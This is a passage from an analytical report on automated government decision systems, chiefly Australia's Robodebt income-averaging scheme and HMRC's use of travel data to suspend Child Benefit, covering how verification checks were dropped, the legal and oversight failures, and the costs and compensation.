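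Kent Police, the first British force to use PredPol, stopped using it in 2018 after five years, saying that it predicted crime well but that it was harder to show that it had reduced crime. Other British forces continued to use predictive policing. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of the country's forces had used some form of it, mostly to predict where crime would happen. That August, the government announced an initial £4 million for a map of England and Wales that would combine data from police, councils and social services to show where crime is likely to happen. It wanted prototypes by April 2026 and a working system by 2030.

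## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and it used the same kind of wage averaging as Michigan's MiDAS. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money, and many of them owed nothing. These errors were much easier to notice than a patrol car sent to the wrong street, yet the scheme lasted more than four years, from 2015 until November 2019. The findings of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) include many of the emails and drafts behind the scheme. These documents show, sometimes day by day, how a department decided to stop checking.

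### The old reviews

For years, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had compared the income that claimants declared with the pay that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the claimant to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information before DHS decided whether to raise a debt.

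According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers seldom averaged a claimant's income over a longer period, and when they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the average was reliable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that this apparently led to few overestimates and even fewer complaints. Some errors may have gone unreported, but an officer who had spoken to the claimant and the employer could at least notice that the claimant's pay was irregular.

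### "Reduced verification"

By 2014 the DHS compliance branch was under pressure to carry out more reviews. Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, collected ideas from his team, which led to a paper dated 28 March 2014 on "Process Simplification" and "Reduced Verification Activity". Under the proposal, DHS would tell a claimant the tax office's figure, warn that it might create a debt, and give a telephone number. If the claimant did nothing, DHS would apply the figure.

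In an email to colleagues, Ryman wrote that he was not sure "reduced verification" was the correct term. The tax data came from a trusted third party, so "why do we need to seek additional verification"? He acknowledged that they would have to make some assumptions about smoothing earnings over a long period. Those assumptions were the weak point, because the tax office had reasonable figures for a person's pay over a year, but the law based benefits on income in each fortnight.

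In June Ryman set out the plan in a minute to his manager. Departmental policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, when neither the claimant nor anyone else could supply better information. He suggested using the government's drive for deregulation to justify changing the policy, since employers would have to answer fewer queries. He also wrote that the legislation was no barrier, which the Royal Commission later called a complete misunderstanding of the section he cited. Ryman was not a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that he knew at the time that the method was unlawful.

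A lawyer in DHS raised concerns that July about the accuracy of the debts. The legal division suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Tenille Collins, who helped develop the proposal, told the Royal Commission that there had been many conversations with the lawyers. As she remembered it, they agreed that wrong debts were nothing new, and that internal reviews and appeals dealt with them well enough.

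The Australian officials explicitly proposed dropping a case check and relying on appeals to catch the mistakes. This could work only if claimants realised that a debt was wrong and could prove it. Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal only implied a similar reliance on appeals.

The economics are clearest in an email of 12 November 2014, in which Jan Bailey, a DHS manager, told a deputy secretary that the department had received 260,000 mismatches for the 2013–14 financial year and could process about 30,000 of them. The proposed method would calculate debts automatically from tax data "without verification from employers". Her manager, Mark Withnell, added that the savings over four years would "likely approach $1b".

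DHS had found 866,857 mismatches from the three previous financial years that no officer had reviewed. At 30,000 reviews a year, clearing them would have taken almost 29 years. The main drawback of the old check was therefore the number of cases it left unreviewed, more than the officers' wages. DHS planned to do without the officers' review, whereas Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, in a similar position with its Universal Credit reviews, hired thousands of reviewers.

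Bailey also said in the email that the highest-risk cases would still get the traditional review. This was a sensible use of officers' time, but it left the weakest check for the people least likely to owe anything, whose automatic debts were therefore the most likely to be wrong. The Royal Commission thought that reviews of the 20,000 or so files already checked for each year had probably found most of the recoverable money.

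### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. Suppose also that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar earned.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
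| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction calculated from the average | No benefit paid | (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 |

The claimant truthfully declared no income while on benefit. But the tax office recorded A$26,000 of income for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it calculates that DHS overpaid the claimant by A$425 on 13 occasions. The false debt is 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. DHS could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,077.50.

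An employer could have prevented this error by giving the exact dates of the job, since the system often averaged income over the period the employer stated. But employers were allowed to state the whole financial year. Even with the right dates, averaging fails when someone works irregular shifts. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out on the policy site Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

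Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a claimant earned A$1,000 in a single fortnight on benefit and did not declare it, the correct debt would be A$425. Spread over the year, the A$1,000 becomes about A$38 a fortnight, which is below the free area, so averaging shows no debt. Anyone designing the scheme only for accuracy would have had reason to worry about both kinds of error.

### What the desk exercises measured

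On 27 November 2014 a DHS project officer circulated the results of applying averaging to tax data for 2010–11. Averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases and no debt in the other 6%. The 94% counts every case in which the formula produced a debt, whether or not the claimant owed one. It would have included the claimant in the illustration, who owed nothing.

DHS did have a better test. According to the Attorney-General's Department, staff in 2014 compared averaged debts with debts that officers had calculated manually, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. That figure counts a difference of a few dollars the same as one of several thousand, so it does not show how large the errors were. But the comparison was the right kind of validation, and the Royal Commission concluded that averaging overwhelmingly produced inaccurate results.

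A memo from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. The overall figure was what mattered for estimating the department's savings, but such a figure can hide much larger errors in individual debts. If two people each owe A$1,000 and averaging gives A$2,260 for one and nothing for the other, the total rises by 13% even though both debts are badly wrong.

### How the proposal got past the lawyers

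Changing the law was the job of the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DHS officials described the idea to DSS at meetings in October 2014. Two DSS officers told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they didn't tell DHS that.

DSS then asked for advice. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director, wrote that averaging was not consistent with the legislation and that some of the debts would be too high. He wrote that DSS could not let any such debt "reach a tribunal", and that someone would have to investigate fully whenever a claimant asked for a review. He added that DHS had the power to ask employers for the information. In-house lawyers gave similar advice on the law. DSS therefore thought the debts would be overturned on appeal, while DHS officials were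 counting on appeals to correct the mistakes.

DSS passed on its objections in January 2015. The Royal Commission found that Withnell's next draft of the briefing for ministers no longer mentioned averaging. The version that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed on 20 February still stated that the plan needed new legislation. By 3 March that statement was gone, and the proposal for the Cabinet stated that no legislation was required and that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

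The Cabinet version of the proposal put gross savings at A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition, and leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that debate.

### From 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week

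DHS ran a pilot in May and June 2015, while it was still building the online system. Staff manually worked through 1,000 cases and then another 1,600. Only about 40% of the people contacted responded, far fewer than the budget had assumed. The rest were due to have averaging applied by default.

The pilot therefore clearly indicated that most debts would come from averages that nobody had checked. It could not show how many of those debts were correct, because DHS did not contact the employers of people who had not replied. Reviewing a few hundred of those people's cases the old way would have given a rough estimate, and 400 reviews would have been 2% of a normal year's work. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but an email that November recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary".

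A manual version of the scheme began in July 2015. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and in early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and then with more senior managers. The online version started in July 2016 with a limited release, which reached about 1,000 people in its last stage. In September DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version, and nobody had tested the new screens on claimants, a step DHS had scheduled for 2017.

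Some of the faults were ordinary software problems. If an employer's name appeared in two slightly different forms, the system could count the same wages twice. It also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Other faults followed from the plan to save on staff. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to reply online. It wrote to former claimants at addresses several years old, and some learned of their debt only when a debt collector rang.

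Those who did receive the letter had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the DHS website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. As in Indiana and Michigan, the burden of proof had shifted to claimants, but in Australia DHS had the legal power to get the missing records from employers and chose not to use it. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

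Newspapers reported an error rate of 20% because about 20% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had not led to a debt. DHS replied that it was only asking for information. It had a point, but neither side addressed the larger problem of how many of the debts from the other 80% were wrong. After February 2017 DHS improved the process and required staff to take a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. About 48% of the people who received a letter under this version ended up with no debt. The cases may have differed, but the increase suggests that many people under the first version had owed nothing and had been unable to show it.

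Even with the manual step, DHS still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations between 2017–18 and 2019–20. An employee with the same annual figure as the computer has no better way of knowing what someone earned in a given fortnight. Outside reviews in 2017 were similarly limited. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that the government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days for a review that should have taken four weeks, and asked that nobody portray its work as an endorsement. The research body Data61 examined the accuracy of the tax office's data, but even perfect annual figures would not have shown what people earned each fortnight.

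### Savings, costs and refunds

In 2015 the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It later extended the scheme to more years of tax data. In its chapter on economic costs, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme included spending on administration, consultants, inquiries and a class action settlement. Its main result was a net cost of about A$565 million, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

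| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$4.772 billion | Savings budgeted from 2014–15 to 2021–22 |
| A$406 million | Savings achieved |
| A$971 million | Cost of introducing, running, suspending and winding back the scheme |
| A$565 million | Net cost (A$971 million less A$406 million) |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts that the government cancelled |
| A$746 million | Money refunded to about 381,000 people who had paid |
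| A$112 million | Compensation from the first class-action settlement |
| A$475 million | Further compensation from the second settlement |

The scheme achieved less than 9% of its budgeted savings. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system also worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to answer questions, which used up much of the money it had hoped to save by using fewer people.

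Press reports give several other totals, most of which are consistent once it is clear what they include. The Royal Commission's wording does not make clear whether the A$746 million in refunds came on top of the A$1.751 billion. Albanese put all the debts unlawfully raised at A$1.76 billion, against 526,000 people, so the refunds are almost certainly part of that sum. People had not paid the remaining A$1 billion or so. The figure of more than A$720 million in LSJ, a law society's magazine, is probably an earlier estimate of the refunds, and the A$750 million in AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* is roughly the Royal Commission's figure rounded up.

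AAP also reports a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, of which only A$112 million was compensation. Refunds made up about A$720 million, and the rest was presumably debts that the government agreed not to collect. According to the technology magazine Information Age, the class-action lawyers claimed that victims had won or recovered more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts (A$1.751 billion), both amounts of compensation (A$587 million in total) and the maximum for legal and administrative costs (A$73.5 million).

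The second settlement, of A$475 million, followed an appeal by the lawyers, who had new evidence from the Royal Commission. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS, a public broadcaster, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, or an average of A$3,800 each. Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Adding the settlement to the Royal Commission's figure brings the government's net cost to about A$1.04 billion.

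These figures do not measure what claimants went through, and the Royal Commission did not try to put a dollar value on it. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debts, and the Royal Commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter. In the cost model's terms, the government at first gained from its own errors, as Michigan did. Having an officer look into the A$5,525 debt in the illustration would have taken staff time and reduced DHS's savings by A$5,525. Refunds and settlements moved much of the loss back to the government only after the scheme had ended.

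### Why the Ombudsman and the tribunal did not stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 after weeks of bad publicity. DSS had its 2014 advice that averaging might not be lawful. It then obtained a second opinion from one of the in-house lawyers who had worked on that advice. She wrote that DHS could use averaging as a last resort if a claimant had not supplied information, but she cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission concluded that a colleague had pressured her.

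DSS at first gave the Ombudsman only the new advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for more, DSS sent the old advice too and said that DHS had since changed the process to let claimants correct the data, although the plan had included that opportunity from the beginning. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging and reported in April that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers cited this report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound.

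In 2019 the Ombudsman nearly raised Robodebt's legality again, in a section of a draft follow-up report. The new head of DHS, Renée Leon, objected that the legal position was "not uncertain", and on 13 March the Ombudsman agreed to remove the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised DHS that a claimant challenging her debt in court had good prospects. Leon did not tell the Ombudsman about this advice.

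Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, set aside debts because average income could not prove what someone had actually earned. One ruled on 8 March 2017 that using averages to raise debts was unlawful. DHS did not appeal. It recalculated the debt in each case it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other claimants could not rely on them, and few people could tell from their debt notice that they had grounds to appeal. If DHS had appealed to the tribunal's second level, the ruling might have settled whether averaging was lawful, but it could also have ended the scheme.

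Michigan's agency had also lost appeals without changing its software. The Australian officials' failure to learn from appeals is more serious because they had decided in advance that appeals would correct wrong debts. DHS even kept a list of the tribunal's decisions, which its chief counsel received in April 2017.

DSS had another opportunity in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging could not determine what a person was entitled to. DSS paid the bill but never asked for a final version. A manager had commissioned the advice after reading an article by Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against the scheme.

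Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court. Five days after Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February 2019, DHS recalculated her debt, and it later sought to end the case by reducing the debt to zero, an approach that had worked in the tribunal. But the government's lawyers had also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about the scheme as a whole. On 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. By then Deanna Amato had brought a second case, and DHS's barristers thought there was no arguable defence to it.

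On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Lawyers for the other claimants started the class action the same day. The Amato case then ended in a settlement, and the court declared that an average was not sufficient proof of a debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of the main claims, and the government agreed to repay the money. The tribunal could correct only one debt at a time, at almost no cost to DHS, whereas the court cases put every averaged debt at risk at once.

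### The corruption findings of 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which held private hearings over 35 days in 2025 and published findings in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to the Cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

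The other four were Morrison, who had since been prime minister; Campbell; Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at DSS. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that none of them had engaged in corrupt conduct under the legal definition. It did not re-examine the scheme as a whole, so it did not settle most of what the Royal Commission said about how they did their jobs. For instance, the Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

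These referrals will not lead to prosecutions. The findings against Withnell and Wilson were made on the balance of probabilities, and their most important admissions are not admissible in a criminal court. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations, on the grounds that the government had already acted on the relevant ones from the Royal Commission in 2023. Those included attaching legal advice to budget proposals and requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had also called for officials to document the assumptions behind promised savings, and for the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle.

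### How much of it was about cost

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, gave considerable weight to hostility towards claimants. Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and ministers regularly spoke of fraud and honest overpayment together, although the evidence showed that fraud was minuscule. When claimants complained to the press in 2017, the office of Alan Tudge, then the minister in charge of DHS, used the media against them, which Holmes called an abuse of power.

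Hostility probably helps to explain why the government looked for savings in welfare and why it took the complaints so lightly. It explains less about the decision to stop contacting employers. Ryman's team proposed that change in March 2014, nine months before Morrison took over the portfolio, and the surviving emails are about capacity, data and deregulation. But the savings drive and much of the rhetoric had already begun by then, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

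Haste caused many of the software faults and limited the testing. The budget proposal went from first draft to Cabinet approval in about three and a half months, and the Royal Commission described a perceived need to "just get it done". But a slower launch with better screens would still have used averaging. The manual version had used it a year before the online system existed, and DHS already had the comparison showing that 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual ones.

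The concealed advice mattered more. If the Cabinet had known that averaging needed legislation, the scheme might well have ended there, and if the Ombudsman had known all the facts, it might have stopped the scheme in 2017. But cost and concealment are compatible explanations. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and the savings depended on averaging. Campbell told the Royal Commission that she had failed to correct the proposal through an oversight, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared her of corruption. On either account, the promised savings had made averaging very hard to give up.

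Cost is therefore the best explanation for why DHS dropped the check, but it explains less well why the scheme continued after early 2017. By then DHS was hiring staff to rescue a system that was supposed to need hardly any, and it was becoming clear that the savings would fall far short, which were good financial reasons to stop. The government also had a financial reason to continue, because it had already counted the savings towards a balanced budget and stopping would have made the budget look worse. But senior people had also spent months telling the public and the Ombudsman that nothing had changed, and the Royal Commission thought several of them were by then protecting their reputations.

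## Child Benefit and border data in the United Kingdom

Robodebt replaced a whole procedure at once, so it is hard to say how much harm each missing step caused. A British scheme comes closer to an experiment. In 2024 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, piloted a way of finding people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. Staff checked payroll records before stopping payments. In 2025 HMRC expanded the scheme and dropped this initial check. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the results of both, but HMRC made other changes at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the check.

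The scheme was only partly automated. HMRC used data matching to select cases and stopped payment by default when it opened an enquiry, but staff read the replies and made the final decisions. HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making even for the suspensions, because an employee following guidance carried them out. In the 2025 version, however, that employee no longer had to look for signs that the claimant was working in Britain.

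### From a flight record to a suspended payment

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants are supposed to report changes, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million that year, or 2% of spending, and claimants who had left the country were one of the main causes.

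The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, receives passengers' details from airlines before they fly. These records show who intended to travel, so they include people who cancelled at the last minute. The Home Office advised HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to determine where someone lived.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, based on the previous year's flights. HMRC first removed 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or being a government employee posted overseas. Experienced compliance officers then checked whether the rest still had a British job by searching the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. This took some judgement, because a company pension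 can look like a wage and a director may draw a British salary while living elsewhere. Self-employed people do not appear in PAYE.

HMRC suspended payments to all the remaining claimants and sent them a letter asking for proof of residence within a month. Those who did not reply lost the benefit, although they could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal. Failure to reply is better evidence here than in Michigan, because someone who has emigrated is less likely to answer a letter or notice a missing payment. But people also fail to reply because they are ill or have moved house, so those HMRC counted as "ineligible" may include some who still lived in Britain.

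The payroll check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 2,245 of them ineligible. HMRC reports this as a hit rate of 61% (2,245 of 3,656), which measures the matching and the payroll check together. The National Audit Office prefers 54% (2,245 of 4,183), which is closer to measuring the matching alone because it also counts the 527 people whom the travel data had wrongly picked out.

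Either figure is impressive, given that the 2,245 were about 1.1% of the random sample. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about half of cases. But during the pilot HMRC also suspended payments to 1,411 people who turned out to be eligible, 39% of those it wrote to. HMRC took the high hit rate as support for suspending payments first and asking questions afterwards.

### Three changes before the rollout

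HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people who had done compliance work for tax credits, an older benefit that closed in April 2025. Their transfer was delayed, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and in May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, gave Parliament a simpler reason, saying that HMRC had removed the check "to streamline the process".

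HMRC was not particularly short of money. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that 15 investigators ran the pilot and that HMRC received funding for 180 new staff. Based on the pilot's results, HMRC expected the scheme and some smaller ones to prevent £389 million of losses over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government usually asks for 3 to 1, so HMRC could have spent several times as much on checking and still met the standard. It could also have waited for the experienced staff. But it had planned to start in April, was already running late, and had forecast £128 million in savings for the first year.

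The same workshop lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, who HMRC thinks were most of those it wrote to. The pilot's form had 14 questions, and the new one had 73 spread across 14 pages. HMRC wanted the extra information because some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It did not test the new form on claimants or consult its own specialists in customer letters.

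The third change, which nobody planned, was that the Home Office's matching covered absences over the previous five years instead of one. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had started. The proportion of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so the change was not obvious from the output.

### Validating one process and deploying another

The 61% and 14 to 1 results came from a process that included experienced officers, a payroll check, a short form and one year of flights. HMRC then ran a process with none of these, so its validation no longer applied, although it had been done properly by the standards of most cases so far.

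The law required HMRC to pilot the data sharing first and a cross-government board to review it. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025, held its workshop in May and asked in June to make the scheme permanent. It did not tell the board about the changes before final approval in July. HMRC was not required to report changes made after the pilot, because the board's job was to decide whether the data sharing was lawful, necessary and secure, while HMRC decided what to do with a match. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks organisations to declare them once a year.

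No single senior official at HMRC was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of dropping the check. An earlier equality assessment had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people affected by the enquiries. That prediction was optimistic even for the pilot, and it became less accurate when HMRC added 59 questions.

### What the payroll check was worth

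The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week and expanded quickly from mid-September. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in all and immediately suspended the benefit in each case.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
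| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

If the payroll check had removed 12% of the rollout's cases, as it did in the pilot, HMRC would have opened about 2,855 fewer enquiries (0.12 × 23,794). This rough estimate is probably too low, because five years of flight data will flag people who spent a few months abroad long ago and have worked in Britain ever since, and payroll records easily clear them. When HMRC brought the check back in late October, it cleared 5,327 people, nearly twice as many. But HMRC had simplified the check and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so it may have cleared some whom an experienced officer would have pursued. The original check would probably have prevented between 2,855 and 5,327 suspensions.

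The fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% is even harder to interpret. The payroll check cannot explain it directly, because both percentages include the people the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision in October to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some people who had left the country regained the benefit by telephone. The longer look-back may also have flagged more people who had since returned. HMRC could have separated these effects by putting a few hundred randomly chosen matches through the pilot's process, but it had no plan to compare the two processes.

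The payroll check would not have protected most of the eligible claimants. The 5,327 people it eventually cleared were 38% of the 14,156 who kept their benefit, which fits HMRC's statement that about 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored automatically by mid-November. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments for a while even with the check. In the pilot, the check spared 527 of 1,938 eligible people, or 27%, and HMRC suspended payments to the rest. Suspending payments before asking claimants about their eligibility therefore seems to have done more damage than dropping the check, but few people noticed this in the pilot because it was small.

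The matching could fail badly on particular routes, as it did in Northern Ireland. Someone who flew out of Belfast, landed in Dublin on the way home and drove across the border appeared never to have returned. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament in a letter that 744 of the 826 people HMRC wrote to there were eligible, a hit rate of 10%. People who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel also appeared not to have returned. HMRC also queried claims for children who had not been born when their parents were abroad.

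### Why the repair took weeks

HMRC noticed the problem around the middle of October 2025, as calls from claimants rose from about 400 in the week of 22 September to 2,800 a month later. By the end of October it had stopped opening new enquiries of this kind and begun checking payroll records for every open case. It set up a dedicated telephone team, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. By mid-November it had finished the payroll checks and restored the 5,327 payments, with arrears. By comparison, Michigan's software made fraud findings for almost two years, and Robodebt lasted more than four.

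The repair was somewhat slower than that suggests. HMRC's busiest week, with 5,240 new enquiries, began on 20 October, after it knew something was wrong. According to Marks, it had confirmed 12,800 people as eligible by the end of December and 14,400 by late July, so about 1,600 had to wait until 2026 for confirmation.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the families found out at once. Their income stopped, thousands of them were affected within a few weeks, and they could ring HMRC. In Michigan, many of the accused found out much later. HMRC's statistics would have been slower to reveal the mistake, since they counted ineligible claims and losses prevented, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. Reporters and politicians also helped. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its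 own articles and the Guardian's with exposing the faulty travel data. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025) records that on 4 November Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked a minister about the stopped payments. Later that month her committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier".

The mistake was also easy to correct. HMRC already held the payroll records, and it trained its new staff to use a simplified check within a few weeks, which suggests it could have done so in the summer. DHS, by contrast, would have had to ask employers what each person earned each fortnight.

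Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Robodebt survived months of it. HMRC could admit its mistake without losing the scheme.

People whose Child Benefit had been wrongly suspended were owed arrears, so their cases saved nothing, and most of the forecast savings came from people who had left the country. By contrast, most of Robodebt's expected savings depended on income averaging. It may also have helped that the decision to drop the payroll check was made in a workshop. No minister or senior official had publicly defended that decision, so none of them lost much by reversing it.

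### Savings and compensation

HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had forecast for the year. Each ineligible claim was worth a little over £6,000, roughly what HMRC had expected, but HMRC found only about 9,300 of them instead of 20,475. This was partly because HMRC paused before starting on about 14,700 matches, which it put off until 2026. If 38% of those people were ineligible, the delay postponed savings of around £35 million. HMRC has not yet published what it spent on the repair, which included answering most of the 22,500 calls it took between August and February.

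By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63 each, or about 22 pence for every eligible person whose payments it suspended. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that claimants' experience was not too bad, but people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, and many would not have thought £63 worth the correspondence. A family with two children gets £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so a six-week suspension meant doing without about £270 until the arrears arrived. In the cost model, almost all of that hardship was an externalised error cost, so HMRC would have had little budgetary reason to keep the check.

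Press reports that HMRC wrongly suspended Child Benefit for more than 17,000 families use HMRC's figures from January 2026, which it later revised down. The National Audit Office's press summary also gives a lower figure, "over 8000", which seems to leave out people cleared by the payroll check.

### The restart

HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026 at 50 a week, rising to 100 in late April. A separate team checked how every case was handled. HMRC again did the payroll check first, and it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. Claimants needed two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office added ferry and rail crossings to its data, and HMRC excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland.

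By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and made the scheme part of its normal business. It had closed only about 650 of them, and Marks reports that almost half of the people in those closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Much of that improvement comes from a change in who is counted. The 39% includes people whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had suspended their payments, while the new process removes such people before an enquiry opens. Without them, the first rollout's figure would also be about half. The new figure could still change a lot, because ineligible cases take longer to close. In the first rollout, the ineligible share rose from 8% in December to 41% by February.

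Child Benefit fraud and error was still an estimated £270 million in 2025–26, and the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) notes that the auditor qualified HMRC's accounts again. HMRC does not expect the scheme to affect that estimate until 2027–28. It now thinks the scheme will save less than the roughly £350 million it promised over five years. To make up some of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to look for absences over a longer period, which it did by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences before the claim began and to avoid investigating the same person twice.

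## Disability and aged-care budgets in Australia after Robodebt

HMRC restored its payroll check within weeks of the first complaints. Australia had far more reason to be careful, because Robodebt had cost the government over A$1 billion and led to a Royal Commission. Yet in November 2025, little more than two years after the commission reported, the government removed aged-care assessors' power to correct the software that sets an older person's funding. It was also planning to take a similar power from the staff who set budgets for disabled people.

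Unlike Robodebt, both systems determine how much help someone will get in future, instead of reclaiming money, and a person still carries out each assessment. Much of the check on individual cases therefore remains, but the assessor can no longer act on what they find.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers into the tool. A fixed set of rules then converts the answers into a funding level under Support at Home, a programme that pays for care in people's own homes. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving the funding.

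The department's guide of May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result, and the software had override buttons, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Since November 2025, assessors have had to accept whatever the rules produce. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says internal emails show that the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, about this three days before the change.

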